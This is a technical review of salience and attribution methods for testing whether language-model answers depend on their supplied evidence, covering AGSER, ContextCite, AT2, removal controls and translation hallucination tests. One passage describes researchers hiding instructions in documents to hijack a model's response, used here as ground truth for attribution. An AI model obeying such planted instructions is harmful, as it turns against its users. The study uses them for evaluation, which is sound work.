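Researchers who delete or replace evidence usually know which text matters, because they chose the question to fit it. A split-and-rerun test has to find that text with a salience score. If the score ranks the wrong tokens highest, a sound answer can look like a hallucination.

### How each measure produces a ranking

An attention ranking orders the tokens by weights that the model has already computed, and these show only where information came from.

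A gradient ranking starts instead from the answer. The tester computes how fast the answer's log probability would change if each number in a token's vector moved slightly. If x_i is the vector of token i and c runs over its entries, one common score adds up the absolute sizes of these slopes:

score(i) = Σ_c |∂ log P(answer) / ∂x_i,c|

The slopes describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, but removing a token is a large change. If the model is almost certain of its answer, every slope can be close to zero even though deleting the book's title would change the answer. A more elaborate method, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one.

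Trial removals measure the large change directly, but the result depends on what fills the gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, fill it with every possible token in turn and weight each by how likely it is in that position. For a response r to a prompt p, the score of token i is:

score(i) = log P(r | p) − log Σ_w P(w | rest of p) · P(r | p with w in position i)

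This leaves no gap in the text, but a token's score reflects only what the rest of the prompt doesn't already imply. In "the United States of America", the other words make "States" nearly certain, so its score would be close to zero.

The methods also differ greatly in running time. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed them on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Attention took 0.31 seconds per review, a simple gradient 0.63 and integrated gradients 6.45. Value Zeroing, which blanks out each token in turn, took 45.2 seconds.

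### Why attention can be high on a token that contributes little

Liu and colleagues define AGSER's score differently in two versions of their paper. The definition given earlier accounts for the size of each token's vector, while the other only adds up the attention weights across heads. If the experiments used the simpler definition, a heavily weighted token with a small vector would count as salient even though it contributes little.

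Language models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, a pattern called the attention sink. A common explanation is that each token's attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is useful.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered the attention sink while measuring how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 positions back was 87% lower than on a token five positions back, but at 100 positions back it was 3.7 times as high as at five. They traced the jump to their sampling, which sometimes included the first token of the text at exactly that distance.

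The attention sink doesn't seem to have distorted the splits that Liu and colleagues print. "Who" is the first word of each question but falls in the non-salient part, probably because the instructions come before it and absorb the excess attention. Punctuation may be more of a problem. The salient parts for *Dreamcatcher*, *Final Stand* and *Nights in Rodanthe* all keep the comma and the question mark, and the one for *Nights in Rodanthe* leaves out the word "author". The question mark is usually the last token of the question, so its score is its attention to itself.

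Dangal and Shakya also tested whether extra attention changes a model's predictions. They added a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and may have got slightly worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But replacing such words damaged predictions, so the predictions depend on them in some way that the amount of attention doesn't capture.

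The experiment tested models of only up to about 3 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but looked for its effects at 40 to 90 positions back.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether salience scores find the tokens an answer depends on in 2019, before today's language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce similar predictions. This can happen because earlier layers mix information between tokens. If the vector for "book" already contains information from the book's title, the model can attend to either "book" or the title and get much the same result.

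Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Shilpika and colleagues, they argued that the value of attention depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it. For a split-and-rerun test, it is enough that removing the highly ranked tokens changes the answer more than removing others does.

Both papers mostly concerned classifiers. Later work on models that generate text suggests that attention contains useful information, but that averaging over all heads can obscure it because the average weights each head equally. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One attention head put high weight on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three kicks, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts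 of the report.

The reliability of averaged attention also varies by model. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ranking sentences by average attention worked almost as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. A tester who has validated attention on one model therefore can't assume it works on another.

The most negative result comes from *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026). They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions with a passage, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They then measured how well attention in one model predicted these changes in another, using r², the share of variation that a straight line explains. The median r² was 0.002, or 0.2% of the variation.

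That figure probably exaggerates the failure. A removal effect is positive if the sentence favoured "yes" and negative if it favoured "no", but attention has no sign. If a model attends equally to two decisive sentences, one favouring "yes" and the other "no", its attention identifies both, yet a straight line relating attention to removal effect is flat. Judging by the paper's formula, the comparison kept the signs. It covered the instructions as well as the passage, and instructions may attract attention without favouring either answer.

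The study also shows that a token's attention score depends on how it is computed. Averaging over heads and layers gave fairly similar scores to taking the maximum, with an r² of 0.67 to 0.96. Scores from attention rollout, which traces indirect routes between tokens, were almost unrelated to either, with an r² of at most 0.054.

### AGSER's layers and the missing random split

AGSER's detection score depends on which layers supply the attention. For the five options that Liu and colleagues compared, the averages were:

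| Attention taken from | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| First layer | 0.794 |
| Last layer | 0.822 |
| Maximum over all layers | 0.836 |
| Middle layer | 0.849 |
| Mean over all layers | 0.886 |

The first layer's score is surprisingly high. On the Movies questions with Llama2-7b, it reached 0.909, compared with 0.935 for the mean over all layers. When the first layer computes its weights, no token has received information from any other, so the weight on a word depends mostly on the word itself, its position and the token at the end of the question. The ranking therefore can't reflect how the model processed the question as a whole.

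The mean wasn't always the best choice either. With Qwen2.5-14b on Movies, the middle layer scored 0.882 and the mean 0.860.

Liu and colleagues do not describe an ablation that replaces the attention ranking with a random one. Such an ablation would keep two thirds of the tokens, as AGSER does, but choose them at random, repeating the choice several times per question. If the AUROC stayed near 0.886, the attention ranking would be unnecessary, and AGSER would only be testing whether an answer stays the same when tokens are removed from the question. A much lower AUROC would show that the ranking helps.

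Comparing the salience ranking with a random choice of tokens wouldn't show what the ranking contributes. Suppose a question has 18 tokens, including a four-token title, and the tester keeps 12. A random choice keeps the whole title only 16% of the time, so it would change many correct answers simply by removing part of the title. Any method that keeps the title whole would change fewer.

A useful second control would be a fixed rule that keeps the title and the words "author" and "year" and drops the rest, since the printed Books questions differ only in the title. If this rule did as well as AGSER, the benefit of attention would come from finding the title, which a tester can do without looking inside the model.

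### Rankings compared with chance

Huang and Chan included a random ranking, which exposed a fault in an earlier measure. That measure keeps each word with a probability equal to its salience score and checks how close the model's prediction stays to the original. A method that gives high scores overall therefore keeps more words and looks better, even if it ranks them badly.

On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of words kept was about 80 for random scores, 17 for attention and 8 for Value Zeroing. The random ranking scored 0.132, higher than every established method (0.032 to 0.089).

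Their correction raises every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would keep half the words on average. Keeping only 30% requires an α of about 2.75, which turns the scores into 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002. The scores stay in the same order, and every method now leaves the same amount of text.

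With this correction, attention does better than its reputation suggests in the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-70B. When the test kept the important words, attention averaged 0.62 over five datasets, the best of all the methods, and random scores averaged 0.51. When the test removed them, attention averaged 0.42 and random scores 0.38, while three gradient methods did slightly worse than random. In the two smaller models, attention did about as well as random scores on the removal test, slightly worse in one and slightly better in the other.

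Most methods beat the random ranking only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the top words were in the wrong order or the models needed more context. AGSER's two thirds is in the range where rankings can help, but a test that keeps only the top few words may do no better than one that keeps random words.

This correction blanks out vectors at random, whereas AGSER deletes text outright. Huang and Chan ran a closer equivalent, in which they removed words from the top of each ranking in steps of 5% and recorded how often the model's prediction flipped. They also ran the test in reverse, starting from nothing and adding the top words first. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all the steps, were:

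| Ranking | Film reviews, top words removed (higher is better) | Film reviews, top words added (lower is better) | Passages, top words removed (higher is better) | Passages, top words added (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.189 |
| Simple gradient | 0.168 | 0.136 | 0.296 | 0.100 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.229 | 0.209 |

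Attention was clearly better than chance at finding the words that made a film review positive or negative. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it was barely better than chance, and the simple gradient did much better. With Mistral-7B, attention was more clearly better than chance on the passage questions, but the gradient still did better.

The passage questions are closer to the task of checking whether an answer came from a supplied document, so these results are some reason to prefer gradients to attention for that check. However, the attention scores came only from the last layer, and averaging over layers, as AGSER does, might have worked better.

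### ContextCite's random removals

ContextCite avoids the problem of interpreting attention by learning its scores from removals. It takes a context, a question and a finished answer, and works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with a probability of one half, and remove the others.
3. Give the model the shortened context and the question, and compute the probability p of the original answer.
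4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random selections, 32 times in the cheapest version that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. Its weights are the salience scores.

If v_i is 1 when sentence i is present and 0 when it is missing, the linear model is:

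log-odds = b + Σ_i w_i v_i

Suppose b is −4, two sentences have weights of 3 and 4, and all other weights are zero. With both sentences present, the log-odds are 3 and the probability is about 0.95. With only the second, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.5. With neither, the log-odds are −4 and the probability is about 0.02.

The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises weights that differ from zero, so most sentences get a weight of zero. This is why 32 runs can be enough for a document of 98 sentences. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k · log d, so a longer document needs only a few more runs unless the answer depends on more sentences.

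Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the linear model on random removals that weren't used to fit it. They ranked these removals by predicted and actual effect, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A user can run the same check on a single answer before trusting its scores, a safeguard that an attention ranking lacks.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, a measure of similarity in meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. When the units were single words instead of sentences, its linear model predicted the effects of removal less accurately, perhaps because an answer depends on many words at once and words depend more on each other than sentences do. Tests that split a prompt by token may have the same problem.

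Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on cases where the true cause was known in advance. They hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and kept the cases where the attack worked. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in more than 95% of these cases. In one apparent miss, the model refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the hidden text, so ContextCite may well have been right.

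The runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. They can be done in parallel, and the same runs are used for every statement in the answer.

### Where ContextCite fails

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to break down when many sentences contain the same information. An example is the obscure bridge from earlier, with two sentences that both state the year. The answer had a probability of 0.98 with both sentences, 0.97 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. A linear fit to these cases, without the LASSO penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 3.89, so it predicts that removing one and keeping the other lowers the answer's log-odds by 3.89. They actually fall by 0.42.

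The held-out check could miss this error. The linear model still puts the cases in the right order, with both sentences first and neither last, so the rankings agree perfectly. To catch the error, a tester would have to compare the predicted and actual log-odds values, not just their rankings.

Like other removal tests, ContextCite gives a supporting sentence a low score if the model can produce the fact without relying on the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this unintuitive but not wrong, because the score is meant to measure what caused the answer rather than what supports it.

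A third failure occurs when a statement follows from an earlier one. Suppose a model uses a document that gives a man's year of birth to write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite examines the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, and the model can work out the age from that. Removing the document then makes no difference, so the age appears to have no source.

### Cheaper successors

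Several methods estimate the effects of removal with fewer removals. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time. It runs the removals on a smaller model, or scores groups of passages first and examines only the most promising ones. Both shortcuts are faster but lose some accuracy.

AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, goes back to attention but learns which heads to trust. It gives each head h in each layer l a coefficient θ, and scores a passage s by the weighted sum of the attention that the answer pays to it:

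score(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_l,h · attention_l,h(s)

The tester sets the coefficients once per model, by making random removals on a set of training examples and choosing the values that best predict the results. A new answer then needs no removals, because the model has already computed the attention. AT2 performed about as well as methods that use many removals for every answer, even when plain averaging was quite inaccurate.

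*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses 1,152 attention values per image region to predict what would happen if the model couldn't attend to that region.

AT2 could replace AGSER's plain average with little extra work per question, but it would still have the limitations of removal, such as failing to detect duplicated evidence.

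An answer can draw on the model's own earlier text, as in the example of the man's age. This matters for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through each intermediate step. Suppose the final sentence draws 80% on a reasoning step and 20% on the question, and the step drew 90% on a fact in the prompt and 10% on the question. A method that counts only direct influence gives the fact a score of zero. Tracing influence through the step gives the fact 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the question 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

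Their method improved the accuracy of existing scores by up to 40% on average. But it sets negative influences to zero, so a keyword that made the model's answer less likely would appear to have no effect. The method would therefore hide the competing keywords that Tong and colleagues found in wrong answers.

*Tokengeist* (2026) uses a similar approach for long conversations with AI agents. With ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, tracing through earlier turns raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. Each use of ContextCite took 64 runs, compared with one for attention.

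### Borrowing a ranking from an open model

A tester without access to a closed model's attention or gradients could use an open model to rank the text by salience, split the prompt by that ranking, and send the parts to the closed model. This works only if the two models depend on the same text. *Surrogate Fidelity* mainly examines whether they do.

The eleven models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, along with open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Chlenski and colleagues compared them in pairs, and the median r² values were:

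| What they compared | Removing sentences | Removing single words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effects of removal | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention (open models only) | 0.904 | 0.801 |

Models that gave similar answers often disagreed about which text mattered. Between one open and one closed model, the median agreement on the effects of removing sentences was 0.404, and the lowest was 0.031. Shuffling the removal effects gave an agreement of 0.175. Repeating the measurement gave at least 0.913, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

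AGSER splits questions by token, so the word-level result counts against using it in this way. The high agreement on attention means that most open models would produce a similar split, but it doesn't show that the closed model depends on the same words.

Rankings carried over better on questions that both models answered correctly, where the r² for sentence removal rose to between 0.51 and 0.56. The ranking is therefore probably least reliable on wrong answers, which are the ones the method is meant to catch.

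Chlenski and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o in individual prompts. In the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. A tester can measure this support before querying GPT-4o and use Qwen's ranking only when one sentence stands out. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not indicate when its picks were right.

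The safest approach is to remove text from the closed model's own prompt. If the service returns token probabilities, the tester can do this for a sample of prompts and measure how closely the open model's ranking agrees with the results. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those services returned no probabilities. With such models, the tester can only compare the written answers.

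## Changes caused by the damaged prompt itself

Even if a ranking finds the right tokens, removing them changes more than the information in the prompt. For example, AGSER turned one question about a book into "Who is the of the what was". If the model then gives a different answer, the cause may be the missing title or the prompt's unfamiliar wording. An unchanged answer can also mislead, because a model may keep giving the same answer to a question that no longer makes sense.

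### Inputs unlike the training data

An altered prompt is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the text the model learned from. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why this matters when a tester removes words from a text classifier's input. Earlier critics had said that when accuracy falls after words are removed, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused it.

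Hase and colleagues consider that argument too weak. They reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because the tester replaced the words and the prediction changed. Their own objection is that people expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random numbers that training started from.

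Their example is a classifier that learns from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of "superb", the tester replaces it with a mask, a token that never appeared in the dictionary. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random starts, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the mask 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20, the measured importance of "superb" is 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second, even though the two copies may agree about every real word.

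The size of the problem depends on how the tester removes the words. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from inputs to two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and measured how much accuracy fell with each of five removal methods. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Blocking attention to the tokens or replacing them with the placeholder lowered accuracy the least. Deleting the tokens and closing the gap, as AGSER does, lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Setting the tokens' vectors to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the placeholder.

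These results don't carry over to every model. BERT was trained to fill in placeholders, which probably explains why it handled them so well, but GPT-2's training included none. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how often the tokens that attention ranked highest preserved GPT-2's prediction better than random tokens did. The figure was 59.8% with deletion but only about 13% with two kinds of placeholder. The ranking was the same in each case, so the placeholders alone made it look far worse than chance.

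Hase and colleagues propose training the model on damaged inputs as a remedy. They add a second copy of every training example, with at least half of its tokens removed at random and the correct label unchanged. The added copies lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points, and almost erased the differences between removal methods.

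Retraining also changed how important the words appeared to be. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing them lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points but the retrained model's by only 31.6. Much of the 55.8-point drop may therefore have occurred because the input was unusual, although the retrained model may also rely on different words.

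That possibility is the remedy's main weakness, because the test then describes the retrained model rather than the one people use. The remedy also requires a tester who can retrain the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same idea in its definition of a faithful explanation, under which masking is valid only if the model saw masked text during training. *Noiser* (2025) doesn't remove tokens but adds noise to their vectors, in amounts too small to change the prediction. This keeps the input close to normal but, like a gradient, measures only sensitivity to small changes.

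### Answers that outlast the question

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that older models could give the same answer after nearly all of the question was removed. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word whose removal should lower the model's confidence least, and stops before the prediction changes. The researchers applied it to questions about a passage, questions about an image, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other. On average, about two words were left.

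In one example, a passage says that Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People did much worse with the reduced versions. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers either the original or the reduced version of 200 correctly answered examples per task. The workers' score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 on questions about a passage, and from 76.1 to 40.6 on questions about an image. For passage questions, workers judged the reduced version more sensible than one with the same number of words deleted at random only 54% of the time.

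Another passage describes where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The question is about the Broncos, but input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. A reader could no longer tell which team the question meant, yet the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the models had never been trained to be uncertain about nonsense. After they trained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, reduced questions about passages averaged 5.0 words instead of 2.3, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

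These models could answer only by selecting words from the passage, which was still in the prompt. The model probably chose the phrase that looked most like an answer. In a split-and-rerun test, an answer like this would seem not to depend on the question, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it came from memory.

Input reduction searches for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged, so it shows that such deletions exist, but not that a typical deletion has no effect. AGSER, by contrast, splits each question only once. The search can also be simple. Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words, using about 1,000 runs per input, and kept the best. In nine of ten comparisons, this preserved the prediction better than LIME, the best salience method they tested. Many different sets of words can be enough to reproduce a prediction, so finding one such set is weak evidence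 that the model relied on those words.

### What happens with larger models

Searches of this kind still work on language models. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) could shorten more than 99.5% of its ordinary text prompts, by about 24 tokens on average, without changing the model's continuation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples while preserving the content of the output. It could remove 86% of the characters for Llama-3.3-70B and 79% for Qwen-2.5-72B, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-8B.

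This doesn't show that the larger models share the fault Feng and colleagues found. Worked examples are repetitive, so a person might manage with a fraction of them. An unchanged answer is a fault only if a sensible reader couldn't have given it from the remaining words, so the comparison with people matters.

Removing words by a fixed rule sometimes lowers accuracy. When *FrugalPrompt* (2025) dropped the 20% of tokens with the lowest salience scores, most models did about as well as before on four tasks. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed more words and chose them by word class. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on arithmetic, science, common sense and questions about passages. Even the mildest level, which removed words such as "the", "of" and "and", lowered accuracy. The next level kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the strictest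 kept no more than 15 nouns and numbers. At the stricter levels, accuracy fell below 10% in the worst cases.

The strangeness of the text can't explain all of this. A filter that keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers also deletes "not" and "who", so it removes information as well as grammar. Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the answer limit from 400 tokens at the first level to 20 at the last, which may have cut off some answers before the model reached the result.

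The models also tended to write more when the question contained fewer words. At the mildest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added about 13 tokens per answer and GPT-5.4 added 18. This can distort the results of a test that uses Rouge-L, which gives a lower score to a longer wording of the same answer.

A model may also refuse to answer a damaged prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers removal tests unreliable for large language models because unnatural text can trigger refusals and because the models can answer from parametric memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports the memory problem with short biographies, where removing the key sentences had a limited effect because models could write plausible text without them.

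### Instability as the warning sign in translation

Researchers in machine translation use a similar test but interpret the result in the opposite way. They make a small change that should not matter, such as adding an irrelevant word, and if the translation becomes much worse, they call the new output a hallucination. This approach comes from a 2018 algorithm, which later studies adapted.

The test relies on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. Let p_n be the share of n-word sequences in the translation that also appear in the reference. Then:

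BLEU = 100 · B · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference, and is 1 for all others. A full-length translation that shares 60% of its single words with the reference, 30% of its two-word sequences, 15% of its three-word sequences and 8% of its four-word sequences scores about 22.

In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) disturbed translations by inserting a marker for an unknown word into the part already written. They counted a hallucination when the normal translation scored at least 20 and the disturbed one scored no more than 3. The first threshold excludes sentences that the model translated badly even without the marker, and the second excludes mere changes of wording.

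Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, altered the source sentence. They used thresholds of 30 and 3, the second applied to similarity with the model's first translation. In one example, removing a few letters turned a good Chinese translation of a sentence about American elections into a notice that administrators may delete comments. From 50,000 source sentences, they collected 1,307 hallucinations caused by an inserted token, 623 by misspellings and 270 by capital letters.

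The two studies disagree about how much the model uses the source sentence when it hallucinates. Ferrando and colleagues found that the model largely ignored it. Xu and colleagues found that the source contributed slightly more than usual, but that the contribution came mainly from a few tokens and hardly changed as the translation went on. The results may differ because of where each study made its change, since an error in the translation so far could draw the model away from the source.

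The translation test and the removal tests are consistent once we ask what each edit does to the information the answer needs:

| Edit | Information the answer needs | Expected of a sound answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant word | All still there | Stays the same | Changes |
| Keep only the salient part | Still there, if the ranking is right | Stays the same | Changes |
| Keep only the non-salient part | Mostly gone | Changes | Stays the same |

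The first two edits test the same thing, so AGSER's salient rerun is close to the translation test. A tester who treats all changes as healthy, or all as suspect, will misread the result of one of the three edits.

The tests still differ in which output is suspect. AGSER treats a change as evidence against the original answer, whereas in the translation test the original output was good and only the output after the disturbance is a hallucination.

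A good but fragile answer may also be a memorised one. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained a small German–English model and estimated how strongly it had memorised each training sentence by comparing its translations with and without that sentence in the training data. They then added a common word to the start of each sentence, trying 30 words one at a time. Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination at least once, compared with one of 100 random sentences. When they measured memorisation by exact matches only, the counts were 8 for the most memorised sentences and 4 for the random ones.

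This makes any changed answer harder to interpret. If a model has memorized a translation together with the exact wording of the source, a tiny edit to the source can stop the model from producing it. A tester could then wrongly conclude that the answer depended on its input, when the model had recited it from memory. The models in these studies were small and trained only to translate, so the effect may be weaker in a large language model that has seen the same fact in many wordings.

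### The effect of instructions

Instructions can change an answer as much as evidence can. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about facts in a public database. The prompt normally supplied about 50 short factual statements and told the model to use only those. The study scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer and equals 1 for a perfect match.

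When Canedo replaced the statements with "No facts are available" but kept the strict instruction, the models scored 0.035. With a permissive prompt and no facts, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. The paper's summary describes the permissive prompt as letting the model combine supplied facts with its own knowledge, but later sections attribute the 0.299 to a plain instruction to answer to the best of its knowledge. With either wording, the models could recall many answers that they didn't give under the strict instruction.

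The difference had already led Canedo to a false conclusion. The first comparison used the strict instruction with facts and the permissive one without them, and supplying correct facts seemed to lower scores by 0.082 on three-step questions and 0.338 on four-step questions. When both conditions used the strict instruction, the facts raised the scores by 0.268 and 0.147, respectively, and Canedo withdrew the original finding. The second increase is based on 12 questions and could be due to chance.

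*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found an even stronger effect with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were about well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. When the model was given no passage and allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. The experiment used only 37 different questions and one small model, and it changed the instruction as well as the passages. But the model clearly could have answered most of the questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the abstentions.

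A remembered answer can look grounded in this way. In the bridge example, a model that is allowed to answer only from the passage could recall "1932", find nothing in the passage that contradicts it, and give it as the answer. When the tester removes the passage, the model abstains, just as it would if it had copied the year from the passage.

When Canedo's models were allowed to use memory, they scored about half as high without facts as with them. Under the strict instruction, their average fell by 94%, from 0.579 with the correct facts to 0.035 without any. A tester who saw only the strict scores might wrongly conclude that the models had almost nothing in memory.

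Abstentions in the puzzle study barely depended on the missing examples, which shows that models don't always follow such instructions. A tester therefore can't assume that an instruction has stopped the model from using memory, or that it has had no effect.

### Controls for a sound test

When a tester removes evidence and the answer changes, the change can have several sources:

observed change = lost evidence + damaged text + changed length + changed instructions + chance

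The sources may interact, so this isn't an exact sum, but it shows what the controls have to do. Each control either makes the same change as the test in some respect while leaving the needed evidence intact, or holds one source constant.

Deleting the same number of tokens at random shows how much of the change any deletion of that size would have caused. Without this comparison, which AGSER's published tests lack, the tester attributes all of the change to the ranking. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20% of tokens ranked by attention or gradients, then compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and ranking, the ranked tokens beat the random ones less than half the time. Gradient rankings accounted for 14 of those 18.

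Raw scores hide this. In a related test on reasoning steps, removing the steps ranked as important from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's work gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, apparently an excellent result, but the ranked steps beat random ones only 19% of the time. With M random selections, the chance of doing this well by luck is roughly:

p = (1 + number of random selections that do at least as well) / (M + 1)

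With 50 selections, p can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. The random deletions should also group words in a similar way to the real one, because deleting 12 scattered words leaves a sentence much less readable than deleting one 12-word phrase.

**Neutral replacement** puts filler where words were removed, so that a change in the answer can't result from broken grammar or from the remaining words moving together. But the filler can itself affect the model's output. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, the salient words in "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" are "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the rest leaves "gorgeous seductive", which preserves 79% of the evidence for a positive label. Filling the gaps with words from other reviews gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves 39%.

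Choosing between deleting and replacing tokens can reverse a test's result. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama-3.2-3B beat random tokens 86.4% of the time with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's figures were 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both, since a result that appears with only one method may be caused by that method.

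Removing a whole passage also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect accuracy. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy falls when a prompt contains a lot of blank space or repeats itself, so a shorter prompt could raise accuracy and hide part of the effect of losing the evidence. The tester should instead replace the needed passage with irrelevant text of equal length, and do the same to an unneeded passage in a separate run.

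Unrelated text seems to do little harm if the evidence remains. When Canedo kept the facts needed for each answer and replaced the rest with facts from an unrelated question, the score changed by only 0.003. But under a strict instruction, irrelevant text can make a model abstain, as in Fasolino's experiment, so this control should be used together with the next one.

Using **identical instructions in every condition** keeps the tester from mistaking an effect of the wording for an effect of the evidence. The instructions must also require the same answer format. Canedo's strict prompt asked for a line beginning "Answer:" and the permissive one didn't, so the scoring program parsed the replies differently. When the correct facts were present, the strict instruction appeared to lower the score by 0.045 under one setting of the program and raise it by 0.039 under another, even though the replies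 were the same.

If the instructions are equally strict in every condition, the model may abstain whenever the evidence is missing, so the tester should run every condition a second time with instructions that allow it to answer from memory. Canedo gave the models another question's facts and allowed them to use their own knowledge. The models averaged 0.551 on questions they could already answer without facts and 0.006 on the rest, so this condition detects remembered answers.

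Running the unaltered prompt more than once shows how often the answer changes by chance. Fasolino ran the model twice on identical prompts at a temperature of 0.1, and the wording matched in only 88.4% of the pairs. Counting every difference in wording as an effect would therefore have produced a false positive in about one case in nine. Only one of the 147 pairs differed in correctness, so comparing correctness gives a much steadier baseline here.

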